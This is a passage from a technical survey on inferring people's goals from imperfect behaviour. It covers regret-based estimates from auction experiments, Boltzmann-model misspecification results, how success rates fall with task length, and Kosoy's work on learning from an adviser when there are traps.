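Finding no response to a modest tax change is therefore weak evidence about what people want. Larger changes are much more informative, since doubling the change reduces the upper bound in the first row to a quarter of its value. A positive response also rules out a true elasticity of zero, although the upper bound is usually much further from the observed value than the lower bound is.

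In a draft from March 2009, Chetty calculates that for most of the tax reforms used in earlier studies, ignoring the reform would have cost people less than 1%. If people tolerate losses of 1%, all fifteen estimates of how taxable income responds to taxes are compatible with a single elasticity. Few of the studies are informative alone, but their ranges overlap only between about 0.47 and 0.54. Leaving out the studies with disputed statistics widens the overlap to 0.3 to 0.54. Chetty calls the numbers illustrative, and they depend on the assumption that everyone in these studies has the same elasticity.

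The published version, *Bounds on Elasticities with Optimization Frictions* (2012), pools existing studies and estimates an elasticity of 0.33 for how much people work and 0.25 for whether they work at all. Small frictions distort the second choice much less, because the loss from choosing wrongly grows in proportion to the tax change rather than to its square.

Chetty's bounds are useful because economic theory has already specified nearly all of the utility function. Most single studies still leave considerable uncertainty about the rest, even though people are within 1% of the best they could do. An observer who knew less about the form of the goal would learn far less from the same 1% tolerance.

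### Rarity as evidence of a goal

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agency, has proposed measures that search over all goals but charge for complicated ones. For each utility function U, the observer asks what fraction of policies would do at least as well as the observed one. The score is

log₂ (1 / fraction of policies that do at least as well) − complexity of U,

and the measure is the highest score that any U achieves. The first term is the policy's rarity in bits, with each extra bit halving the fraction. The full version also allows for the agent's beliefs about its environment and charges for their complexity.

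The quiz shows how the rarity term behaves if we compare a student's answers with uniformly random ones. Of the 1,024 ways to answer ten two-option questions, eleven have at least nine right answers. Getting nine right therefore has a rarity of log₂ (1,024/11), about 6.5 bits. For longer quizzes the rarity is much greater:

| | 10 questions | 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of possible gain at 90% right | 80% | 80% |
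| Rarity of getting at least 90% right | 6.5 bits | 56 bits |
| Rarity of a perfect paper | 10 bits | 100 bits |
| Rarity under a constant utility function | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The student's share is the same for both quizzes, but the longer one is much stronger evidence that she is trying to answer correctly. Her answers are no evidence for a constant utility function, because every policy does equally well under it. They are almost no evidence for the opposite goal, because if she wanted wrong answers, nearly every randomly answered paper would do at least as well as hers.

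However, uniform comparison doesn't rule out the goal of doing exactly what she did. Suppose a program that marks the 100 answers is 30 bits long. The goal of answering correctly then scores 56 − 30 = 26. A utility function that rewards only the exact answers she gave, including her ten mistakes, has a rarity of 100 bits. Describing it takes 30 bits for the right answers and about 44 for the positions of the mistakes, so it also scores 26.

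Kosoy breaks this tie by giving simple policies more weight in the comparison. A policy whose shortest program has k bits gets a weight of about 2⁻ᵏ. The student's exact answers then have a rarity of only about 74 bits, which the complexity of the utility function cancels. The core of Kosoy's reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is that a utility function that merely rewards the observed behaviour is about as complex as the behaviour, so it scores close to zero. Armstrong and Mindermann look for the shortest description of the planner and reward function together, whereas Kosoy looks for a simple goal that is hard to achieve.

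The same change removes most of the credit for answering correctly, because anyone with the marking program can easily write a perfect paper. A high score requires a goal that is much easier to state than to achieve. Even chess does not qualify under this version, because a short program could in principle play perfectly by searching every possible game, given far more time than is physically available. Kosoy therefore regards this version as a toy model and expects a realistic one to penalize computing time as well as program length.

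The reply succeeds against the contrived goals in the earlier table, but it doesn't prove that behaviour identifies a unique goal. Kosoy conjectured that if a policy is perfectly optimal for two computable utility functions, the two must be locally equivalent, meaning that around each possible course of events, one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. After a reader raised an objection, Kosoy agreed that the conjecture is false as stated. If we lower any utility function's values to zero after an action that the policy never takes, the policy remains optimal, but the new function isn't equivalent to the original. The same problem arises with the no-regret learner who watches only one film, since we can't tell from her choices how much worse the other films are.

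Kosoy thinks a modified conjecture may be true, and argues that an assistant doesn't need to know the exact utility function if it can find behaviour that performs well under that function. But she notes that the inference would be close to exact only for an agent with an extremely high score, and such an agent is already nearly optimal. To do better than the person it observes, an assistant would need an advantage, such as more computing power or additional actions.

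## Tests against people whose goals are known, and the cost of a wrong model

To test whether these methods recover real goals, researchers need people whose goals they already know. The main tests described here use auctions and simple games in which the unknown part of the goal is a single number. This removes most of the ambiguity that arises when the goal could be anything.

### Inferring what a click is worth

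Search engines sell advertising positions in a new auction for each search. Each advertiser bids a price per click, and the search engine weights the bids and gives the best positions to the highest weighted bids. An advertiser pays only when someone clicks, and the price is the lowest bid that would have kept the position. The search engine can see the bids, clicks and payments, but not v, the value of a click to the advertiser.

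Economists had usually inferred v by assuming an equilibrium, in which every bid is the best reply to the others. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, assume only that advertisers learn well enough to have little regret. Regret has a narrower meaning here than in the earlier sections. It is how much more profit the advertiser would have made with the best *fixed* bid, chosen in hindsight, if everyone else's bids had stayed the same.

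Suppose an advertiser keeps changing her bid and gets 100 clicks for $100 in a week. The auction records show that a constant low bid would have brought 80 clicks for $60, and a constant high bid 110 clicks for $115. For each candidate value of a click, the observer can calculate her profit, the profit from the better fixed bid, and the difference between them:

| Value of a click | Her profit | Best fixed bid's profit | Regret | Regret as a share of the best |
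|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | $50.00 | $60.00 | $10.00 | 16.7% |
| $1.83 | $83.33 | $86.67 | $3.33 | 3.8% |
| $2.00 | $100.00 | $105.00 | $5.00 | 4.8% |
| $2.50 | $150.00 | $160.00 | $10.00 | 6.3% |

The next step is to collect every pair of a value v and a tolerated regret ε that fits her bids. A pair fits if no fixed bid b′ would have raised her profit by more than ε:

v × (extra clicks from b′) ≤ (extra cost of b′) + ε.

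Each fixed bid rules out some pairs of value v and regret ε. The low bid requires v to be at least 2 − ε/20, and the high bid requires it to be at most 1.5 + ε/10. If the observer tolerates a regret of $10, v can be anything from $1.50 to $2.50. If the observer tolerates no regret, no value fits. To get a single estimate, Nekipelov and colleagues choose the pair with the smallest relative regret, which gives a value of $1.83 here.

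This is close to an optimality-fraction model. A relative regret of 3.8% means she earned 96.2% of the profit the best fixed bid would have earned, measured from a baseline of zero profit. The method therefore picks the value that makes her look most competent. If her true value is among the candidates, the estimated relative regret can't exceed her actual relative regret, but it can be much lower.

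The weaker assumption requires little extra data. Under mild conditions, the error in the estimated set of pairs shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of auctions, only a logarithmic factor more slowly than the error of a comparable equilibrium method.

Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to a week of data from Bing. The nine accounts they used were all in one industry and changed their bids often, some several times an hour. For nearly 30% of the ads in an account, some value per click fitted the bids with almost no regret. For the rest, the smallest relative regret was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40%. Bids averaged about 60% of the estimated values. Nekipelov and colleagues suggest that the ads with high regret were still in a learning phase. They couldn't check the estimates, because only the advertisers knew what a click was worth to them.

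### Players with assigned values

Nisan and Noti (2018), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, could check estimates of players' values because they had assigned those values in an experiment. The 120 participants were split into 24 groups of five. Each group competed for five advertising positions in 1,500 auctions, one per second for 25 minutes. Each player randomly received a value of 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins per click, and the final payment depended on the coins earned. Half the players were told their value, and the others had to work it out from their earnings.

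Half the groups used the payment rule described above, called the generalized second-price rule. The other half used the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, under which bidding one's true value is always best. Even so, the players kept changing their bids, and did so more often as time went on.

In the second half of the session, the players' regret was 10–20% of the best fixed bid's profit in each version of the experiment. It varied far more with the value a player was assigned, from less than 6% for players with the highest value to more than 50% for those with the lowest. Because values were assigned at random, differences in education or personality can't explain the gap. A player with a low value does best by accepting a poor position, but many of these players kept bidding for a better one.

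Overall, minimum regret was about as accurate as the equilibrium methods. Under the VCG rule, its root-mean-square error was 23.37% of the true value, compared with 23.38% for taking the player's average bid. Under the second-price rule, its error was 25.5%, compared with 28.9% and 30.6% for two equilibrium methods. Only the difference between 25.5% and 30.6% was statistically significant.

The errors were largest for the least competent players. Under the VCG rule, the error was about 40% for the lowest value and 13% for the highest. Under the second-price rule, minimum regret overestimated the lowest value by 37% on average. The method fits a goal that makes the behaviour sensible, so overbidding raised its estimate of how much clicks were worth to these players.

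Nisan and Noti suggest that a desire to win may explain the overbidding. An experimenter can control what players are paid for, but not everything they care about. If these players enjoyed winning for its own sake, the assigned value was not their whole utility function, and the higher estimates partly reflect a real goal.

### Weighting values by regret

Minimum regret uses only the lowest point of the regret curve. In *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (2018), Nisan and Noti use the whole curve. They average all the candidate values, giving more weight to those with less regret:

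estimate = Σ v exp(−λ × regret(v)) / Σ exp(−λ × regret(v)).

Their example comes from an experiment by the economists Selten and Chmura, in which pairs of players repeatedly played a simple game. The first player chooses Up or Down, and the second chooses Left or Right. Down pays the first player 9 against Left and 10 against Right. Up pays x against Left and 0 against Right, and the observer has to infer x. In one session, the second players chose Left 68% of the time, and the first players chose Up only 11% of the time.

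An equilibrium method assumes that someone who uses both actions is indifferent between them. Down earned 0.68 × 9 + 0.32 × 10 = 9.32 on average and Up earned 0.68x, so setting them equal gives x = 13.7. This calculation ignores how rarely the players chose Up. The minimum-regret method, using whole numbers, gives 13.

The regret curve gives more information than its minimum at x = 13.7. Regret rises by only 0.07 for each unit that x falls below 13.7, but by 0.61 for each unit that x rises above it, because with a large x the players would have lost a lot of payoff by choosing Down so often. With λ = 3, the candidates 10, 13 and 17 get weights of 0.37, 0.70 and 0.002, and the estimate is about 10.2, close to the true payoff of 10.

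Quantal regret combines the two families. It takes its exponential weights from the Boltzmann model but applies them to the regret of a whole record instead of to single actions. Like the optimality-fraction model, it needs no account of how the player makes each mistake. As λ grows, the weight concentrates on the value with the least regret, so minimum regret is the limiting case. At λ = 0, the estimate is the average of all the candidate values. Nisan and Noti suggest setting λ so that an extra regret of about 3% of a typical value makes a record e times less likely.

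Nisan and Noti's method is not a full probability model. It treats the normalising term as constant, but in a real Boltzmann model for whole records that term would vary with the candidate value. The method also uses average regret per round, so a record twice as long with the same average regret gives the same weights. Under an ordinary Boltzmann model, the longer record would make the estimate more certain.

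They tested the method on the auctions and on the complete data from Selten and Chmura, which cover 12 games and 108 sessions of eight players, with 200 rounds in each. In the games, they hid each of the eight payoffs in turn and estimated it from the rest. The root-mean-square errors, in coins or payoff units, were:

| | Equilibrium | Minimum regret | Quantal regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-by-two games, payoffs 0 to 22 | 3.41 | 3.25 | 2.29 |
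| VCG auctions, values 21 to 45 | 6.46 | 6.26 | 4.22 |
| Second-price auctions, values 21 to 45 | 9.73 and 9.87 | 8.02 | 5.09 |

Quantal regret was significantly more accurate than every alternative in all three rows. The minimum-regret figures are for a version that minimises absolute regret. In the auctions, the relative version that Nekipelov and colleagues proposed did worse, with errors of 7.15 and 11.06.

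Part of quantal regret's advantage in the auctions may come from the range of candidate values. The method averages over candidates, which pulls its estimates towards the middle of the range, and the true values happened to be near the middle. Nisan and Noti considered values from 1 to 60, which average 30.5, and the assigned values averaged 33. Guessing 30.5 for everyone, regardless of their bids, would have given an error of 8.8, lower than that of either equilibrium method in the second-price auctions. Quantal regret did much better than that guess, so its estimates also drew on the bids. In the two-by-two games, quantal regret still worked well with wider ranges.

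Minimum regret did better than quantal regret in one analysis. In half of the games, the two players' payoffs always added up to the same total, so the observer could combine evidence from both players about each payoff. Combining it reduced the error to 1.66 for minimum regret and 1.94 for quantal regret. Averaging over many candidates seems most useful when the evidence is weak.

### Comparison with the Boltzmann model

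These tests did not include an ordinary Boltzmann estimate. *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (Noti, 2021) added one, using the same two-by-two games. The estimate applies the exponential rule to each action's expected payoff, given how the other side plays. In the example above, the log-odds of Up are ln(0.11/0.89) = −2.09. With β = 1.05, the expected payoff from Up must be about 2 less than that from Down, so the estimate of x is 10.8.

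Noti also tested three other models of imperfect play. In action sampling, players respond to a small sample of their opponents' past moves. In payoff sampling, they compare small samples of the payoffs from each of their own actions. In impulse balance, they lean towards the action that would have given a higher payoff in the last round, and losses count double.

| | Root-mean-square error | Estimates within 3 of the true payoff |
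|---|---|---|
| Quantal regret | 2.32 | 81.1% |
| Action sampling | 2.39 | 85.4% |
| Payoff sampling | 2.59 | 85.0% |
| Impulse balance | 2.81 | 82.1% |
| Boltzmann | 2.82 | 82.5% |
| Nash equilibrium | 3.41 | 68.9% |

All four models of imperfect play beat the equilibrium method. Quantal regret had the lowest root-mean-square error, but only its advantage over impulse balance was statistically significant. The Boltzmann estimates were more often close to the truth than quantal regret's, but also more often far from it, and large misses raise root-mean-square error disproportionately. So the data don't show that quantal regret is better than the Boltzmann model in general.

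The comparison may slightly favour the Boltzmann model, because its β of 1.05 was the value that best fitted these same 12 games with all the payoffs known, whereas quantal regret used the rule-of-thumb value λ = 3. Noti also fitted λ to 11 games at a time and used it on the twelfth. The fitted values averaged 2.64, and the ranking of the methods did not change.

In all these experiments, players made the same kind of short decision many times. A bad bid cost a player money for as long as it stood, but she could change it a second later, and no mistake reduced what she could earn in later rounds. Success in these experiments is therefore little evidence of success in tasks where one mistake spoils everything that follows.

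The best fixed action is also a poor standard for many other tasks. If half the statements in a 100-question true-or-false quiz are true, answering "true" every time earns 50 points. A student who scores 60 would therefore have negative regret, even though she falls 40 points short of the attainable utility V*, which is 100. In a game, this standard also holds the other players' actions fixed, although they might have responded if the player had acted differently.

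### What the Boltzmann model tolerates

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) ask which departures from the observer's model of the demonstrator still leave the inferred reward function usable. They suppose the observer has unlimited data and so knows the demonstrator's policy exactly. The observer then finds the reward function that would produce this policy under the model.

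They use two standards. The weaker one requires the inferred reward function to have the same optimal policies as the true one, which is enough for an assistant that can find an optimal policy. The stronger one requires the two functions to rank all policies in the same order, which also helps an assistant that has to choose among imperfect policies. For an observer who assumes the Boltzmann model, the results are:

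| How the demonstrator actually behaves | Same optimal policies | Same ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the Boltzmann model with a different β | Guaranteed | Guaranteed |
| Always gives the best action the highest probability and never rules any action out | Guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Sometimes gives a worse action the highest probability | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Discounts the future at a different rate | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
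| Faces different consequences of actions from those the observer assumes | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

A wrong temperature does so little harm because it only rescales the inferred rewards and leaves their order unchanged. Ghosal and colleagues did find damage in their simulations, but their observer had only a few pieces of feedback, so a β that was too high made it overconfident. It also considered only reward functions of one overall size, so it couldn't correct for a wrong β by rescaling.

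The second row covers people whose errors don't depend on the stakes. Suppose options A, B and C are worth 1, 0.9 and 0, and someone picks A 90% of the time and B and C 5% of the time each. A Boltzmann observer correctly infers that A is best but concludes that B and C are equally good. If A later becomes unavailable, the inferred rewards give no reason to choose B over C.

Systematic errors are more dangerous. If a misleading sign sends the commuter to the wrong platform on 40% of her visits, the observer still infers that she wants the right one, but at 60% the observer infers that she wants the wrong one.

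A wrong discount rate can also reverse the inferred goal. Suppose someone can choose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 in two steps, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.6. Waiting is worth only 0.72 to her, so she usually takes the immediate reward. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.9 infers that the later reward is 0.72/0.81 = 0.89. The observer therefore ranks it below the immediate reward, although it is actually twice as large and would be worth waiting for at the assumed rate. Skalse and Abate prove that errors of this kind affect a broad class of models, not only Boltzmann ones.

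The assumption of perfect optimality allows no departures, even by the weaker standard. An optimality-fraction model with a lower α does allow them, because its set of possible goals includes the true one whatever pattern the person's errors follow, as long as she reaches the share α. If α is too high, the observer may rule out the true goal. An observer who assumed that every player in the auction experiment reached 90% of the best fixed bid's profit would have ruled out the true values of many players with the lowest value. Assuming 40% would have kept more of them but left a wider range of candidate values.

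### How small errors in the model affect the inferred reward

Under Skalse and Abate's standards, two reward functions are either equivalent or not, so the standards can't show whether a small error in the human model causes only a small error in the inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) measure the model's error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the assumed policy from the true one, and the inference error as the squared distance between the inferred and true reward parameters.

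Their first result is that, when actions are continuous, a person's policy can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model for every goal and in every situation, while the observer's error in inferring the goal is more than half the largest possible squared distance between goals. This can happen even if every observed action is the person's most likely one.

The construction changes the policy only at the observed actions. Suppose actions range from 0 to 1, and θ measures the goal, with higher values for people who prefer larger actions. The observer sees the action 0.9 and, using a Boltzmann model, infers a θ close to 1. But suppose people with θ below 0.001 are a billion times as likely as the model assumes to choose actions extremely close to 0.9. Then θ is probably below 0.001. If the affected interval is a trillionth wide, these people choose an action in it only about 0.1% of the time,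 and the divergence is about 0.02. A narrower interval makes the divergence even smaller.

Real people are unlikely to have biases aimed so precisely at the actions in one dataset. Hong and colleagues rule out such cases with a condition called strong log-concavity. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, to curve downwards at a rate of at least c. Roughly, if raising a parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action more attractive again. The condition must hold for both the true policy and the assumed one. Then

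expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × expected divergence,

where the divergence is an average over the situations the person actually reaches. Halving the error in the model halves the bound.

The guarantee weakens as c shrinks. Suppose a person chooses between an option worth θ and one worth 0, and the Boltzmann model has β = 1. The curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the better option. If accuracy can be as high as 90%, c is 0.09 and the multiplier 2/c is 22. If it can reach 99%, the multiplier is about 200. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the most competent people, because their choices barely change when the stakes rise further. Hong and colleagues also give a simple navigation task in which the condition fails.

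The divergence can be bounded for two particular biases. If a person misjudges the effects of actions by at most Δ, the divergence is at most 2mRΔ / (1 − γ)², where m is the number of actions, R is the largest reward and γ is the discount factor. With two actions, R = 1 and Δ = 0.01, the bound is 4 when γ is 0.9 and 400 when γ is 0.99. Both are too large to be useful, and the bound grows as the distant future matters more. The bound for a wrong discount factor has a similar form.

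In simulations, the errors in the inferred reward were much smaller than these bounds allow. Hong and colleagues simulated people who had false beliefs about the effects of actions, cared too little about the future, or had too little practice. In each case, small errors in the model led to small errors in the inferred reward.

In the test on human data, ten people played a game in which they tried to land a spacecraft on a pad, and the observer had to infer the pad's horizontal position. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer that assumed near-optimal play inferred the wrong position. Hong and colleagues trained one program to imitate all ten players, then gradually mixed its behaviour into the observer's model. The error in the inferred position shrank as the model approached the imitated behaviour, and there was no sign that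 a small error in the model caused a large one in the inference.

This evidence is encouraging but limited, because only one number was unknown and the "human" policy was a program's average of ten people's behavior. Mixing also improves a model smoothly, whereas a researcher who adds one bias to a model may leave out a second bias that offsets the first.

### Two checks for a given record

An observer can often tell from a record of a person's choices whether the Boltzmann model describes that person well enough. One check is to group the choices by the gap in value between the options and see whether errors become rarer at the predicted rate as the gap grows. The commuter's record, discussed earlier, failed this check.

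Suppose someone makes 100 choices at each of three stakes and errs ten times at each:

| Value gap | Actual errors | Errors predicted with β̂ = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 26 |
| 2 | 10 | 11 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 |

The fitted model reproduces the total loss of 60 but gets the pattern badly wrong, by far more than chance could explain. By Skalse and Abate's results, an observer can still infer from such a person's choices which option is best, but the sizes of the inferred differences and any forecast for higher stakes would be unreliable. If the person usually picked the option that the observer believes is worse, that would be a worse sign, because it suggests a systematic mistake or a wrong goal, as a negative β̂ does.

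This check requires value gaps that come from a source other than the choices being tested, because a Boltzmann observer who is free to choose the values can fit almost any error rates.

The other check is to predict choices that the observer has not used for fitting. Fitted to the two lower stakes alone, the model has β̂ = 1.43 and predicts about one error in the 100 choices at the highest stake, but there were ten. It gives these choices an average log-probability of −0.44, which is better than a coin toss (−0.69) but worse than a constant error rate of 10% (−0.33). An observer should always include a simple baseline like the constant error rate, because it is easy to do better than random choice.

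An optimality-fraction model doesn't predict single choices, but the observer can still test the share of the possible gain over random choice that a person achieves. At the two lower stakes, this person achieves 80%, so the observer might assume α = 0.75. The model then allows an average of up to 12.5 errors per 100 choices at the highest stake, and the person makes ten. The prediction succeeds partly because any number of errors below the limit would satisfy it.

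When the goal is unknown, the held-out choices should come from situations in which the best action depends on which candidate goal the person has. Otherwise a model that assumes the wrong goal can predict the choices as well as one that assumes the right goal. For tasks with several steps, the observer should also hold out complete runs rather than single steps, because one misunderstanding can cause several errors in the same run.

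## Long tasks: how the Boltzmann model fails

The Boltzmann model fails on long tasks when one mistake spoils the steps that follow. Length alone is not a problem. In the additive task, a student with β = ln 9 gets 90% of the answers right whether there are ten questions or a thousand, so an observer can measure β on a short quiz and use it for a long one, provided the student doesn't tire.

### The all-or-nothing task at four lengths

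Suppose a student wins the prize in 90% of runs with ten questions. If each answer is right with probability p, then p¹⁰ = 0.9, so p is 0.9895 and the action-level β is about 4.55. With the same β and T questions, the student would win in 0.9^(T/10) of runs, which is 35% at T = 100 and 0.003% at T = 1,000. To win 90% of runs with 1,000 questions, the student would need a β of about 9.16. This is only about double the original β, but it requires reducing the error rate from one answer in 95 to one in 9,500.

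The path-level version does far worse. Fitting it to the same ten-question record gives β ≈ 9.13. With that β, it predicts success in 0.9% of 20-question runs, compared with 81% for the action-level version. This is because each extra question roughly doubles the number of losing paths, which grows from 1,023 at T = 10 to 1,048,575 at T = 20, while the weight of the winning path stays at exp(β).

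| Questions | Action-level, β = 4.55 | Path-level, β = 9.13 | Path-level if the quiz ends at the first mistake, β = 4.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 20 | 81% | 0.9% | 82% |
| 100 | 35% | effectively 0 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 0.003% | effectively 0 | 8% |
| β needed for 90% at 1,000 | 9.16 | 695 | 9.10 |

With 20 questions, the path-level student gets the first one right only 50.4% of the time. If she answers the first 19 correctly, she gets the last one right 99.99% of the time. The soft values from the first section explain why. After a wrong first answer, 19 questions remain on which any answer is as good as any other, and the model's bonus for randomness makes them worth 19 × ln 2 / 9.13 = 1.44, which is more than the prize.

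The last column of the table shows that the collapse comes from how the analyst counts paths. If the quiz ends at the first mistake, there are only T losing paths, and the predicted success rate is 90 / (90 + T). The student and the prize are the same, but the analyst no longer counts each way of finishing a lost quiz as a separate path. The similarity weights that Bobu and colleagues propose would have the same effect if the chosen features ignored everything after the first mistake.

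The action-level forecast of 35% is correct if the student's accuracy doesn't depend on the length of the quiz and her errors are independent. Even then, the forecast is imprecise. If she won 90 of 100 ten-question runs, the likelihood-based 95% interval for her success rate runs from 83% to 95%. Raising both ends to the tenth power gives a forecast of 16% to 59% for 100 questions.

### Stakes, checking and unnoticed mistakes

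So far the prize has been worth 1 at every length. Suppose instead that it grows with the quiz, so that a perfect score on 100 questions is worth 10. With β = 4.55, the model then predicts a mistake in fewer than one run in 10¹⁷. Students may take more care when the prize is ten times larger, but not that much more. A constant β therefore implies a very low chance of success on a long task if the total prize is fixed, and almost no chance of a mistake if the prize grows in proportion to length. Before comparing β across lengths, an analyst has to decide whether to measure utility in fixed units or as a share of what the whole task offers.

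A real student facing 100 questions may also check her answers. If she catches nine in ten of her errors, her apparent β rises from 4.55 to 6.85, just enough to keep her success rate at 90%. If the analyst's list of actions doesn't include checking, her β seems to rise with the length of the quiz, when in fact she is spending more time on each answer.

The action-level model predicts that a student will answer as if by coin toss after her first wrong answer, because it assumes she knows she has already lost. But a student who hasn't noticed her mistake will carry on as carefully as before. The model gives ten right answers in a row after an error a probability of 1 in 1,024, so a few such runs are enough to refute it. Computing action values from what the student believes about her situation fixes this, but the analyst then has to model her beliefs as well as her errors.

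### Errors that persist

Multiplying the probabilities of success at each step is valid only if errors are independent. Suppose a task consists of tying the same knot T times, and nine people in ten know the right method while the tenth always ties it wrongly. The success rate is then 90% at every length. A group whose members each make independent slips on about one knot in 95 would also have a 90% success rate for ten knots, but its rate for 1,000 knots would be 0.003%.

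Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) argue in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* that people's errors tend to persist. In their example, someone walks to work by route A four days running, although route B is shorter. If the goal is known, the path-level Boltzmann model still predicts route B on the fifth day with the same confidence as on the first, because it too treats errors as independent.

Their alternative applies the exponential rule to whole policies:

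P(π) ∝ exp(β × expected total reward of π).

A person draws one policy and keeps it. Each action the observer sees changes the probabilities of the policies she might be following, and therefore the forecast for her next action. The rule also needs a base distribution, which weights the policies before reward is taken into account. Laidlaw and Dragan use a Dirichlet distribution with a concentration of 0.2, which favours policies that nearly always give the same action in the same situation.

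Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between two options, and the reward term gives "always choose the better one" nine times the weight of "always choose the worse one". With the same base distribution, the model starts by giving the better option a probability of 82%. After she has chosen the worse option four times, this probability falls to 7%. The ordinary Boltzmann model's forecast, with a fixed β, would not change.

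Laidlaw and Dragan tested the idea on Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. They used recordings of pairs of people playing on three kitchen layouts, and predicted each action from everything before it. Each game lasted three minutes, or about 1,200 time steps. The ordinary Boltzmann model did no better than random guessing on any layout. The policy distribution did nearly as well as a model trained to imitate other people's recorded games, although it had seen no human data before the game it was predicting. It did better with a concentration of 0.2 than with 1, which supports the assumption that people are consistent.

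The comparison with random guessing makes the Boltzmann model look worse than it is. Most of the recorded actions were "stay", meaning the player did nothing for that step. When Laidlaw and Dragan left these out, the Boltzmann model's predictions improved but were still worse than the other two models'. They also didn't fit β to the players. They set the temperature to 0.1 for both models because higher temperatures produced policies that scored almost nothing. A β fitted by maximum likelihood can't do worse than random guessing on the data used to fit it, since β = 0 is random guessing.

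To separate the effect of consistency from that of reward, Laidlaw and Dragan also made predictions from a random collection of policies, ignoring the reward. Over all actions, this method did about as well as the full model, largely because it kept predicting "stay". It did poorly when the "stay" actions were excluded, so knowing the players' goal does help to predict their other actions.

They then trained artificial partners for the game. Partners trained with the policy distribution generally scored higher than partners trained with the Boltzmann model when each was paired with a program that imitated human players. Surprisingly, giving the partner a memory of the other player's actions made little difference. The policy distribution may therefore help by preparing the partner for a wider range of players, more than by helping it adapt to the particular one it meets.

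The policy distribution still has the difficulty with stakes. Total reward grows with the length of the task, so the same β penalises a bad habit a hundred times as heavily over 100 days as over one. An analyst who keeps β constant will predict that bad habits disappear from long tasks.

### How people's success falls with length

Few studies measure how often people succeed at tasks of different lengths. The research organisation METR collected some evidence when it asked skilled people to attempt mainly technical tasks, to set a scale for measuring AI systems. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, compares the human results with a *constant hazard*, meaning that the chance of failing in the next minute is the same however long the person has been working. Under a constant hazard, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, as in the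 action-level forecast for the all-or-nothing quiz.

People succeeded at about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. With a constant hazard, their success rate would fall to 25% at 3 hours, 6.25% at 6 hours and about 0.4% at 12 hours, but the actual rate at 12 hours was above 20%. Ord suggests that people may be good at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the pattern may come from combining people of different ability. Even if each person has a constant hazard, successes on longer tasks come increasingly from the most able people, so the group's success rate falls more slowly than it would under any single constant hazard.

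The same effect can make β seem to depend on length even when each student's β is the same at every length. Suppose students' error rates follow an exponential distribution with a mean of about one question in 90. As a group, they win the all-or-nothing prize 90% of the time with ten questions, 47% with 100 and 8% with 1,000. An analyst who fits a single β to each length gets 4.55, 4.89 and 5.99.

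*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports other problems with the human data. Many people failed because they lacked the relevant expertise or gave up for unclear reasons. The payment scheme encouraged them to guess quickly or quit early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. None of these failures is a slip at one step among many, and someone without the relevant expertise may fail even a short task. The study also measures a task's length by how long successful people took, which probably understates the length of the longest tasks, where success rates were often below 50%.

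Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that better data of the same kind would not settle the cause. Survival analysts often describe success at length t with a Weibull curve,

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ),

where s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if κ = 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. Zhao cites an estimate of about 0.37 for people. With this value, a 50% success rate at 1.5 hours implies 22% at 12 hours, which agrees with Ord's reading of the chart. But if tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, a curve with κ = 0.37 can arise from tasks whose individual hazards fall, stay constant or even rise.

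Repeated attempts at the same task can distinguish these cases, provided that the attempts are independent and the spread of difficulty is the same at every length. If each task has a constant hazard, two attempts at a task of length t both succeed as often as one attempt at a task of length 2t. If the hazard falls during each task, the two attempts both succeed less often than that. This experiment is hard to run with people, because someone who tries the same task twice remembers the first attempt, and using two different people reintroduces differences in ability. The existing evidence therefore counts against extrapolating one constant error rate from short tasks to long ones, but doesn't show whether individual people make fewer mistakes as they go on.

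### Learning from an adviser when there are traps

Kosoy has also worked out how competent a Boltzmann-style demonstrator must be for a learner to rely on them over a long horizon. In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a learner who doesn't know the environment or the reward function has an adviser who knows both. At each step, the learner either acts or lets the adviser act and watches. The environment may contain traps, so the learner can't safely learn about it by trial and error.

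Kosoy normalises utility so that a whole future is worth between 0 and 1:

U = Σ e^(−n/t) rₙ / Σ e^(−n/t),

where rₙ is the reward at step n, also between 0 and 1. The parameter t is the planning horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter. On this scale, a mistake that costs one step's reward loses about 1/t, while a trap loses a fixed share of everything, however long the horizon is.

The adviser is β-rational if the probability of each action is at most exp(−β × loss) times the probability of the adviser's most likely action. An action's loss is the gap between its value and the value of the best available action. The action-level Boltzmann policy satisfies this condition with equality. Kosoy proves that if β grows faster than t^(2/3), there is a learner whose shortfall from the best possible utility approaches zero as t grows. The proof covers any countable list of candidate environments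 that includes the true one.

The exponent 2/3 comes from balancing two losses, as a reader explains in the comments. The learner acts alone whenever some action has an expected loss below the threshold t^(−1/x)/β, where x is still to be chosen.

- **Acting alone.** The learner does this on most of the roughly t steps that matter, so the total loss is about t × t^(−1/x)/β = t^(1−1/x)/β.
- **Delegating.** An imperfect adviser loses about 1/β each time. The learner delegates about t^(2/x) times, because each delegation yields information in proportion to t^(−2/x) and the learner needs only a limited amount to identify the true environment. The total loss is about t^(2/x)/β.

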